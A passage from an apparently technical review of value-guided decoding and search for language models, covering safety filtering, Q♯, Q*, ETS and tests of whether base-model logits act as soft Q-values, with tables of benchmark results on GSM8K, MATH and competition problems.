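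The experiments used Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on three safety datasets. Compared with controlled decoding, ARGS and a rejection-sampling method, filtering kept responses much closer to the base model's at similar levels of safety. It lost about as much helpfulness as the other methods for a given gain in safety, and sometimes less. The methods differed most when the base model's response was already safe. In those cases, the other decoders often made responses less helpful and occasionally unsafe, while filtering caused no significant loss. When the base response was unsafe, all the methods performed similarly. The same Llama model supplied the safety labels for training and for these tests, so any systematic errors in its labels would affect both.

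Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the value estimates to test their argument that a threshold tolerates errors better than an exponential does. The table shows the share of harmless responses without noise and with the most noise, which had a standard deviation twice that of the estimates.

| Dataset | Base model | Filtering, no noise | Filtering, most noise | Controlled decoding, no noise | Controlled decoding, most noise |
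|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

Filtering was safer in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level, but its average fell more with noise, by 2.7 percentage points between the two columns, compared with 1.0 for controlled decoding. Noise had little effect on controlled decoding because it used a very weak setting, η = 5, at which even a value gap of 1 changes the odds between two tokens by only 22%. Filtering used α values of 0.45, 0.85 and 0.65 on the three datasets, in the order of the table. It could therefore alter up to 85% of the responses that were already safe on PKU-SafeRLHF, where its lead was largest.

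## Results on mathematical reasoning and search

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so these experiments need no judge that might favour length or style. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or missing one. This reward is harder for the value network to predict than the one in the preference experiments, because one wrong step can ruin a solution that reads well.

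### Q♯ on school and competition problems

Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They guided chat versions of Meta's Llama models with a 1-billion-parameter value network and η = 0.1. They compared Q♯ with the expected-value rule of controlled decoding. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one response per problem, and the KL divergence from the base model.

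| Base model and test | No guidance | Expected-value rule | Q♯ | KL, expected-value rule | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The difference in KL is the clearest result. Q♯ was also more accurate than the expected-value rule in every row, but by only 0.6 to 2.2 points. The standard error of a single score is about 1 point on GSM8K and 2 on MATH. When the researchers took the most common answer among eight responses, Q♯ was also more accurate in all four settings, by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

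One GSM8K problem asks how many dozen cookies a person must bake to eat two a night for 30 days. The base model calculates a total of 60 cookies but then answers seven dozen. The guided model divides 60 by 12 and answers five dozen.

A value network of the same size also helped a much larger model, raising Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1% on MATH. A network with 3 billion parameters raised it to 64.1%. Llama 3 70B improved only from 45.6% to 46.4%, and its accuracy with majority voting over eight responses did not improve (55.6% without guidance, 55.5% with it). Zhou and colleagues suggest that guidance made answers to hard problems more varied, which helps a single response but makes a correct majority less likely.

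They also varied η on held-out GSM8K problems. Q♯ had higher accuracy than the expected-value rule at a given KL, and its KL grew slowly as guidance became stronger. The expected-value rule needs a much more careful choice of η because its accuracy fell below the base model's under strong guidance.

### How far the results are from the exact rule

Llama 3.1 8B gained less than three points on MATH, far less than it would have with exact soft values. At η = 0.1, the exact rule multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000, so if the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, the guided model would solve it 99.6% of the time.

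The KL figures also indicate that the learned values are inaccurate. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, the exact rule's KL on that problem is at most log(1/p), which is 4.6 for a 1% chance. The exact rule could reach a KL of 8.69 only on problems that the base model solves about once in 6,000 attempts or less often, yet Q♯ averaged 8.69 with a base model that solves 44% of the problems. The sampling settings may account for some of the excess, but most of it probably comes from changes to the text that didn't improve correctness. The value network limits accuracy here, and the additive formula has hardly been tested with accurate values.

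Zhou and colleagues also used the trained network to score complete solutions. Choosing the best of eight unguided responses gave 85.9% on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B and 54.0% on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 78.4% and 46.7% for a single guided response. Generating the eight responses takes about seven times as much computation. Guiding all eight made almost no difference, giving 86.0% and 54.0%. When the answer was instead chosen by a majority vote weighted by the network's scores, guidance added 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH.

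### Which parts of Q♯ matter

The next table shows the results of changing one part of Zhou and colleagues' method at a time. The problems come from parts of the training sets that the researchers set aside for these comparisons, so the scores are not comparable with the test results above.

| Version | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | MATH, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, two rounds of data | 83.5 | 68.5 |
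| One round | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| One round, a score for the whole vocabulary at once | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| One round, squared-error loss | 81.4 | 65.4 |
| One round, training on one prefix per response | 80.5 | 64.5 |

Training on every prefix after the switch to the base model, instead of only the first, made the largest difference. These prefixes share a final reward and are not independent examples, but the extra data outweighed that drawback.

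Zhou and colleagues think the standard V-type network beat the whole-vocabulary Q-type network because it does more computation per candidate, with slightly fewer parameters. The whole-vocabulary network began training with the output layer of a small Llama model, so its initial scores were that model's next-token logits. The standard network began with a random output layer and still did better. If logits were already close to useful values for correctness, one might expect starting from them to have helped the whole-vocabulary network, although the two designs differ in other ways.

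### How search uses the values

Value-guided decoding generates one response without revising earlier tokens. Search algorithms use the same kind of value network to compare several partial solutions and select which to continue.

Beam search over blocks, with a budget of N and a width of w, keeps N/w partial solutions. In each round, it samples w continuations of each from the base model and keeps the N/w extended solutions with the highest values. If w equals N, the search keeps only one solution per round, which is the blockwise guidance of Mudgal and colleagues.

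*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes best-first search as an algorithm that keeps a list of every unfinished solution, extends only the one with the highest value by several possible next steps, and adds the results to the list. If a promising line of reasoning turns out badly, its value falls and the search returns to an older alternative. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) traces this approach to GPT-f, a theorem prover that chose its next goal using either a value function or the total log-probability of the steps so far.

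Monte Carlo tree search goes further by revising its estimates of early choices as it learns more about what follows. It repeatedly walks down the tree of partial texts, choosing at each prefix the token with the highest

average value found after a + c · π_ref(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where N(s) and N(s, a) count earlier visits to the prefix and to the token, and c is a constant. When the walk reaches a new prefix, the value network scores it, and the algorithm adds that score to the averages of all the prefixes above. The base probability decides which tokens the search tries first, but its influence fades as visits accumulate.

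In *Don't Throw Away Your Value Model!* (2023), Liu, Cohen and colleagues applied this procedure to language models trained with PPO, which trains a value network alongside the policy. Developers usually discard this network after training, but their method, PPO-MCTS, uses it during generation. On four text-generation tasks, PPO-MCTS produced text that scored better than samples from the PPO model alone. The value network suits this search unusually well because it learned to predict the rewards of the same model that the search guides.

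Sampling from the reweighted distribution depends only on how much the token values at a single prefix differ, so an error that shifts all of them equally cancels. Beam search and best-first search need only a correct ranking, but they compare continuations of different prefixes, so the same error can make them pursue the wrong one.

In beam search and best-first search, the base model only proposes continuations, and its logits aren't part of the score unless the designer adds them. As with blockwise guidance, an improvement is therefore weak evidence about whether base logits are soft Q-values.

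### Q*: best-first search over reasoning steps

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-step Reasoning for LLMs with Deliberative Planning*, introduced Q*, a best-first search that resembles the A* algorithm for finding shortest paths. It ranks each partial solution s by

f(s) = g(s) + λ · max_a Q(s, a)

Here g(s) scores the steps already written, and the second term estimates the best reward still reachable. A step is usually one line of the solution, and the maximum is taken over six candidates from the base model. For MATH, the researchers set g to zero, so only the value network guided the search.

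To train the network, they sampled several completions after each step and labelled the step with the reward of the best one. The label is meant to be the reward of a perfect continuation, but it depends on how many completions they sample. If the base model succeeds 5% of the time from some step, the label is 1 with probability 0.56 when they sample 16 completions. The average label is the probability that at least one completion succeeds. It rises with the base model's success rate, so both rank steps in the same order.

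The table compares Q* with choosing the best of six complete responses using the same value network.

| Base model and test | No search | Best of six | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 65.2 | 74.5 | 78.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, MATH | 41.9 | 46.8 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, MATH | 50.8 | 54.3 | 55.4 |

The two Llama models were fine-tuned differently for mathematics. Adding a second network that scored the steps already written raised Q*'s accuracy on GSM8K to 80.8%. When the researchers instead used the value network as a reward for PPO training, the model reached only 67.6%, though it no longer needed search.

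Q* generated more text than best-of-six. Both methods collected six finished solutions per problem, but Q* also generated six candidates every time it extended a partial solution. Wang, Deng and colleagues report no comparison at equal compute, so the extra candidates could explain some or all of Q*'s gains.

### Equal budgets on long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so scoring every token would be slow and would give small errors many chances to accumulate. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead used beam search over blocks of 4,096 tokens. They guided DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a large reasoning model.

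Their value network has 1.5 billion parameters and predicts whether a solution will end correctly, end incorrectly or exceed the length limit. To train it, they generated partial solutions with models of four sizes and had the smallest model finish each one from several random points. This gave 2.5 million labelled completions for about 45,000 problems.

The test set was 120 problems from American high-school competitions held in 2024 and 2025. The first row of the table shows results for a single response. Within each column, majority voting and search could generate the same amount of text, equivalent to 256 responses for the smallest model, 128 for the next and 64 for the largest. The value network added less than 1% to the computation because it scored only the ends of blocks.

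| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 19.4 | 38.2 | 49.8 |
| Majority vote | 39.7 | 50.5 | 59.6 |
| Value-guided search with weighted vote | 45.7 | 56.4 | 61.0 |

For the smallest model, a majority vote weighted by the value network's scores reached 43.2% without any search. So 3.5 of the 6 points gained over plain voting came from judging finished answers better, and 2.5 came from guiding the solutions as the model wrote them. Search did not show the same benefit when the researchers returned the single highest-scoring answer instead of taking a vote.

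To test whether the values mattered during the search, Wang and colleagues chose each block at random but kept the weighted vote at the end. Accuracy fell across the budgets they tried. Mixing random and guided searches gave an accuracy between the two, as one would expect if the intermediate values carry information.

On the 2024 AIME competition, blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best at every budget tested, among sizes from 16 to 16,384. Since the models could write at most 16,384 tokens, this size allowed only about three choices before the end of a response, which is much coarser than tokenwise guidance. Like the advantage of blocks in the preference experiments, this result suggests that the network can identify a solution that is going well but not which individual words are responsible.

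Some of the benefit may come from finishing within the length limit. Up to half of the smallest model's unguided responses ran into that limit, and unfinished solutions counted as failures in the network's training. Guided responses were about 12% shorter on average.

The gain shrank to 1.4 points for the largest model, and on one of the four competitions, search scored 59.6% against 67.0% for plain voting. Wang and colleagues think the larger model's reasoning was too unlike the text the network had trained on, and recommend collecting new completions from stronger models. The smaller budget may also have reduced the gain.

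### ETS: the soft value without a value network

In all these experiments, a poor result could come from the formula or from the network that supplies its values. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, removed the network. Their method samples M candidate blocks from the base model, has the base model complete each of them K times, and estimates the soft value from the rewards:

Ŵ(candidate) = average of exp(r/η) over its K completions

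It then picks a candidate with probability proportional to Ŵ and repeats from there. Because the candidates already appear in proportion to their base probabilities, weighting them by Ŵ approximates sampling in proportion to base probability times exp(soft value/η). Li and colleagues prove that the output converges to the exact target as M and K grow, with an error bound proportional to the number of guided choices.

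In a worked example about the profit from renovating a house, η is 0.1 and each of five candidate openings gets three completions. Ŵ is 1 for the three candidates with no rewarded completions, about 7,343 for the candidate with one, and about 14,685 for the candidate with two. The method chooses the candidate with two rewarded completions with probability 0.67 and the candidate with one with probability 0.33. The expected-value rule would have favoured the former by 28 to 1 because of one extra success in three completions. The soft rule is less sensitive to this kind of noise because, at small η, its weights are nearly proportional to the success rate.

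Fresh sampling removes errors in a learned value, but the decoder still needs a reward for each completion, and a real user doesn't know the correct answer. In the main experiments, a completion therefore gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common answer so far, which makes best-of-N the same as majority voting.

On GSM8K, Li and colleagues also ran ETS with a reward based on the true answers. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 89.4% of problems without guidance, 94.2% with the voting reward and 97.6% with the true reward. With its own average log-probability as the reward, it solved 88.7%, slightly fewer than without guidance. The true-reward run is the closest the experiments come to testing the formula with accurate inputs, and it worked well. But best-of-N with the true reward, which succeeds if any response is correct, scored 98.1%. Since simple selection does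 just as well when the reward is exact, the result supports weighting continuations by how well they are likely to turn out, but it doesn't favour a particular interpretation of the base logits.

The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B with the voting reward. The model's optional long reasoning mode was off. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, trained the model for 205 steps on MATH problems.

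| Method | MATH, up to 512 tokens | MATH, up to 1,024 tokens | AIME 2024, up to 6,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 60.0 | 67.2 | 16.3 |
| Best-of-N | 65.2 | 76.2 | 18.2 |
| ETS | 72.4 | 76.8 | 18.5 |
| ETS, completions from a smaller model | 66.2 | 75.0 | 22.4 |
| GRPO training | 69.2 | 77.0 | 21.6 |

ETS beat best-of-N by 7.2 points when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but by only 0.6 points when the limit was 1,024. Much of the gain at 512 tokens may therefore have come from choosing solutions that finished within the limit. ETS was also slower in the 512-token test, taking about 9.9 times as long as an ordinary response, while best-of-N took 6.1 times as long. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, ETS was more accurate than the alternatives at similar running times.

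In the fourth row, a model with 1.7 billion parameters writes the trial completions. Each completion's weight is multiplied by the ratio of its probability under the large model to its probability under the small one, which corrects the average for the change of model. The correction adds noise, and accuracy on MATH fell. On the harder AIME problems, the compute saved by using the small model allowed many more completions, and accuracy rose by almost four points while running time fell. The number of completions evidently mattered more on AIME than the quality of each one.

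Li and colleagues also tuned the base model's sampling temperature for each test, from 0.25 for programming to 1.5 for GSM8K. A temperature of 0.25 multiplies all the base logits by four, so tuning the temperature meant finding the right weight for those logits by experiment. If the logits were soft Q-values on the same scale as the reward, one setting should have suited every task. They could still be soft Q-values on a different scale, because the reward they imply has no fixed scale.

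### Guidance after reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues treated ETS as a replacement for reinforcement learning and did not apply it to the GRPO model. Wang and colleagues tested guidance after reinforcement learning more directly. They trained the smallest DeepSeek model further with PPO, using correct answers as the reward, and then guided it with their existing value network. Value-guided search still beat both plain and weighted voting at equal budgets. PPO-MCTS had already improved PPO-trained models on other kinds of text.

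In theory, guidance can help even after perfect training. If training has multiplied each response's probability by exp(r/η₁) and guidance multiplies it by exp(r/η₂), the two together are equivalent to a single correction with a smaller temperature η, where 1/η = 1/η₁ + 1/η₂. Guidance then increases reward only by increasing divergence.

That can't be the main explanation for the PPO result. Wang and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight of only 0.0001, so, ignoring a small entropy bonus, an optimal model would have almost always solved any problem that the original model could occasionally solve. The trained model fell far short of this. Its advantage over the original shrank as the number of attempts grew, and on two of the four competitions the original was more likely to find a correct answer within 32 attempts. Wang and colleagues suggest that training made the responses less varied.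 The search was therefore correcting a model that had not fully optimized its reward, and whose logits were still imperfect values for correctness even though it had been trained for correctness.

It remains unclear how much a strong reasoning model would gain from guidance. The guided 14-billion-parameter model solved 61.0% of the competition problems by generating as much text as 64 responses, while OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, solved 69.8% with a single response.

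## Tests that use the base logits themselves as values

If base logits are already useful soft Q-values, a decoder should not need a value network. Searching for text with high logits should find good answers, and training a model with its own logits as the reward should improve it. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 start from this idea and test it against measurable outcomes, such as correct answers.

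### Where the identity ends

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, state the modest version, that a language model is an optimal soft Q-function "under some reward". Their proof constructs the implied reward, which exists for any logits at all. Correctness enters only with training. Their method, DVO, splits solutions into steps, estimates the value V̂ of each partial solution by Monte Carlo tree search with checked final answers, and adjusts the model π until

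η · log( π(step | s) / π_ref(step | s) ) ≈ r(s, step) + V̂(s′) − V̂(s)

Ordinary soft Q-learning uses the log-sum-exp of the model's own logits as the value of s. DVO uses the search's estimate instead, so the information about correctness comes from outside the logits. Three rounds of training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 74.6% to 80.6% on GSM8K and from 22.5% to 26.5% on MATH, while the best of four alternative methods reached 76.6% and 24.1%. Accuracy fell noticeably when a shorter search made the value estimates worse. Training can evidently make logits encode values for correctness, but the size of the gain suggests that they didn't encode them very well before.

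In *Supervised Optimism Correction*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token training on worked solutions, produces logits that approximate the optimal Q-function. They reach this conclusion by giving a correct solution a reward of 1 at the end and nothing earlier. With no intermediate rewards, each token's log-probability is the value of the new prefix minus the value of the old one. The log-probabilities of a partial response therefore sum to its last logit minus the log-sum-exp at the prompt.

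Assuming zero intermediate rewards is harmless by itself, because some choice of offsets always makes them zero. But the final reward is then the log-probability of the whole response, plus a constant for the prompt. Replacing that reward with 1 for a correct answer adds a claim about quality that the mathematics doesn't establish, so it needs evidence.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, extend the argument to pre-training. They show that maximising the likelihood of text has the same form as offline inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a Q-function that explains an expert's recorded choices. The algebra is right, since the two objectives differ only by a constant factor. They conclude that pre-training builds a reward that captures the logical consistency of the data. This follows only if the people who wrote the text chose their words for logical consistency. A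 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the argument's assumptions.

The softmax leaves the offset at each prefix free, although Chen, Jiang and colleagues also argue that it fixes the offset and so makes the reward unique.

### What beam search over the logits finds

Beam search looks for the answer with the highest total log-probability, while greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step. If total log-probability tracked correctness, the wider search should give better answers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared the two on Qwen models, using five beams. Beam search did much worse on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter base models. The 7-billion model solved 54.6% of 500 MATH problems with greedy decoding and 8.8% with beam search. The 1.5-billion model, however, did better with beam search on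 all three of their tests.

They attribute the failure to over-optimism. Fine-tuning supervises only the prefixes that appear in the worked solutions, so logits elsewhere can be too high, and a search for the maximum finds those errors. Their correction adds a second term to the training loss:

−λ · log Σ_a exp(ℓ(s, a))

Minimising this term raises the log-sum-exp, and therefore the implied value, at every prefix of the worked solutions. The experiments use λ = 0.2. The table shows the percentage of problems the 7-billion-parameter model solved before and after fine-tuning on about 10,000 correct solutions.

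| Training | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, beam | MATH, greedy | MATH, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 8.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 87.3 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 41.4 |
| Fine-tuning with correction | 86.7 | 87.9 | 53.4 | 60.4 |

Across three model sizes, two training sets and three tests, the correction improved beam search in all 18 comparisons, by 0.3 to 33.2 points, but lowered greedy accuracy in 12 of them. Most of the largest gains came from reversing losses that beam search had caused. On GSM8K, the corrected model solved 87.9% of problems with five beams, while the ordinary fine-tuned model solved 87.3% without search. The gain on MATH was larger, from 56.0% to 60.4%. Values of λ from 0.1 to 0.3 worked about equally well for this model and training set.

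The explanation in terms of values is less well supported than the result. Adding a constant to all the logits at a prefix lowers the new loss term but changes neither the probabilities nor the beam search, so the benefit must come from some change in the probabilities. The term may make the model more confident in tokens it already favours, because its gradient raises each logit in proportion to the token's current probability. Zhang, Yang and colleagues justify the term by arguing that neighbouring prefixes should have equal values when intermediate rewards are zero. Under the soft Bellman equation, the values are equal only where the model gives the written token a probability of 1.

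Calling the original logits overestimates is also misleading unless the reward is named. They are exact for the implied reward, and beam search finds text that scores highly on it. They are too high only as forecasts of correct answers. The results for the larger models are therefore evidence that the implied reward differs from correctness, and that strong optimisation reveals the difference. Some of the failure may have a simpler cause. Every extra token lowers the total log-probability, so standard beam search favours responses that end early.

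Rafailov and colleagues found that beam search helped their DPO models up to a point, but they had trained those models on human preferences between summaries.

### Rewarding a model with its own probabilities

Another direct use of the logits is to train a model on the reward they imply. If each token's reward is its log-probability under a fixed model, the best policy at any single step is to write the most likely token, however empty the resulting text. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this danger a triviality bias.

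An entropy bonus softens this effect without adding any knowledge. With a bonus of weight η, the optimal policy gives each complete response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x)^(1/η). At η = 1 this is the original model. At η = 0.5 the policy squares each response's probability and then normalises, so three possible responses with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 end up at about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005. Accuracy improves if the most likely response is right and falls if it is wrong.

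Chen, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call mimetic bias: the reward measures how likely a step is, whether or not it is sound. Early in training, their score barely separated valid reasoning steps from invalid ones. Their method, LC-ERD, therefore samples 64 solutions per problem, keeps those whose final answers pass a check, and combines their logits into a consensus distribution. Each token's reward is its log-probability under the base model plus a term for moving closer to the consensus. The derivation of this reward starts with the log-sum-exp values, then adds a shaping term that cancels them exactly. The method never tests whether those values predict anything.

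On MATH, LC-ERD raised Qwen2.5-72B from 46.2% to 65.2%, compared with 53.9% for a method that trains on endogenous rewards without the consensus. The 53.9% result is more relevant here because LC-ERD's extra gain depends on checked answers, though sharpening could account for some of the improvement from 46.2% to 53.9%. LC-ERD's reported rise in "logic consistency", from 48.1 to 91.2, is weak evidence of better reasoning because the score measures agreement with the same kind of consensus that training rewards. The proof that checking removes the bias assumes that a correct answer implies valid reasoning, but in one of the paper's own examples, two errors cancel out to give the right answer.

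### Logits trained to be values

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate models to generate text and to value tokens. The reward model, Q-RM, has logits Z(s, a) like a language model's but never generates text. Training uses pairs of correct and incorrect solutions and pushes the average Z over the correct solution's tokens above the average over the incorrect solution's tokens.

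Their main proposition is that Z and the optimal soft Q-function differ from their own averages at a prefix by the same amount. This follows from writing one policy as a softmax in two ways. In the report's notation, the full relation is

Q(s, a) = η · Z(s, a) + c(s)

where c(s) is the same for every token at the prefix. The relation is linear with slope η, so the equality as they state it requires η = 1, while their experiments set the corresponding parameter to 0.2. The difference matters little in practice because they standardise the scores before using them.

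The proposition does not determine the offset c(s), which is also undetermined for a base model. The training loss does constrain it, because the loss compares raw logits instead of probabilities. To justify comparing raw logits, Chen, Yang and colleagues assume that the optimal policy is almost deterministic, which makes the log-sum-exp nearly equal to the largest logit. They then replace the remaining differences between largest logits with a fixed constant. So the useful information in Z comes from correctness labels and an approximate loss, and the theorem would hold equally for a Q-RM trained on random labels.

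They used Q-RM, built from Llama 3 70B, as the reward for training a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO.

| Reward used in PPO | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.1 | 27.6 |
| One score per response | 66.3 | 27.2 |
| Log-ratio from a DPO model | 68.7 | 27.4 |
| Q-RM | 72.2 | 33.0 |

The DPO model takes its token rewards from the probabilities of a model that also generates text. In one example, it gave large rewards to line breaks but not to the numbers that determined the answer. Q-RM worked better as a training signal, even though it ranked complete responses less accurately than both alternatives. Chen, Yang and colleagues did not test Q-RM as a guide during decoding.

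### One network, two ways to read out a reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, keeping the network, data and loss the same and changing only how the reward is computed. They trained two kinds of reward model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The explicit kind multiplies the network's final hidden representation h, a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and response, by a learned vector u. The implicit kind uses η · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), the same log-ratio that some decoders use for guidance.

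Razin and colleagues showed that implicit models can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This disproves a popular explanation for the models' weakness, that they must learn to do both. An implicit model can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/η). If that probability started at 10^−12, it can remain negligible. They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every vertex of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, against 98.0% for the explicit model, but never generated a correct route.

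The actual cause lies in how training on one response affects another. Suppose the network's hidden representations stay fixed. After one small update on a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the explicit reward of a new response changes in proportion to

h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻)

If the new response means much the same as the preferred one, their representations are usually similar, so the new response's reward rises even if the wording differs. In an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the responses share tokens. For example, if the answers to a single prompt are one word long and "Yes" is preferred to "No", the update raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No". The logits of "Sure" and "Nope" don't change, so the model doesn't learn which of the two is better. If "Yes" was already more likely than "No", the probability of "Sure" falls, because the probabilities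 must add up to 1.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed representations, an implicit reward model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at chance, 50%. They then tested longer answers, training all the weights of four small models to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both scored 100% on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit ones fell to about 2%, so they almost always preferred the wrong answer.

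The next table shows average accuracy for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics, worded differently | 98.8% | 51.5% |
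| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models were better in one important case, judging mathematics and code after training on chat, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Elsewhere, the implicit models still did worse when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, leaving only log-probabilities, and when they trained the explicit models on every intermediate token.

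These models all received preference training, so the experiments don't measure what a base model's logits contain. They do identify a general difficulty with using logits as values. "Sure" and "Yes" can lead to equally good outcomes but still need different logits if people use one more often. A separate reward head doesn't have to match how often people use each word, so it can score both by their shared meaning.

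### What a decisive test would need

In a useful test, reading the base logits as values and reading them as plain probabilities give different predictions about future reward. High probability for good continuations fits both readings, because people often write correct things and an accurate model of their text will do the same. The predictions differ when the familiar continuation is wrong, as in a well-known puzzle with one condition altered. If the logits are values for correctness, they should be higher for the unfamiliar right answer. The star graphs of Zhou and colleagues were a small test of this kind, and on new graphs, picking the first step by the base logits did no better than chance.

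The log-sum-exp of the logits allows a stricter test, because the model's probabilities don't determine it. Researchers could take many partial solutions to the same problem, have the base model finish each one 64 times, and record the share of correct answers. They could then check whether the log-sum-exp at the end of each partial solution predicts that share. The partial solutions should have equal lengths and end in the same token, since a soft value with an entropy bonus also rises with the number of ways to continue. The log-sum-exp should also improve on a forecast made from probabilities alone, such as the likelihood of the text so far and the entropy of the next token.

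Even a strong correlation would need careful interpretation, because the offset can change without affecting the model's probabilities. Most language models compute each logit by multiplying the hidden state h by a vector for that token. Adding the same vector w to all the token vectors adds w · h to every logit at a prefix and changes no probability. An engineer could therefore build the explicit reward head of Razin and colleagues into a language model's offsets without changing the text it writes. So the test must use the offsets that training produced, without fitting anything to the outcomes, and the correlation should recur in models trained separately from different starting points. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which uses logits to detect false statements, attributes their useful magnitudes to initialisation and regularisation, because the training loss does not determine them.

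One could also train a small predictor of the outcome on the model's hidden representations and compare it with the log-sum-exp of the logits. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for individual neurons that predict the chance of a correct final answer. If the trained predictor works and the log-sum-exp doesn't, the network contains information about the outcome that its logits don't encode as a value.

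Minut and colleagues (2026) report the closest published experiment in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*. They measure a discrepancy between energies at successive steps. With the usual definitions of energy, this discrepancy is the difference between a token's logit and the log-sum-exp at the next position, which is the token's implied reward at η = 1, up to a sign. They found that it correlates with factual errors on nine benchmarks, in both pre-trained and instruction-tuned models. Their conference slides report that it outperformed trained classifiers on new datasets.

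This is real evidence that raw logits carry information about truth, but it falls short of the test above. The method judges an answer already written instead of forecasting how a partial response will end. It also has to locate the exact answer first, because punctuation and words that open a sentence produce false alarms. And the discrepancy can be written as

log π(a | s) + [ log-sum-exp at s − log-sum-exp at s′ ]

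so part of it is the token's ordinary log-probability. The soft Q prior reading gains support only if the part in brackets predicts errors by itself. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) uses raw logits alongside normalised likelihood to rank scientific hypotheses, on the grounds that normalising can distort a model's confidence. It reports better rankings than prompting a model to act as judge, but a finished hypothesis has no future reward left to predict.
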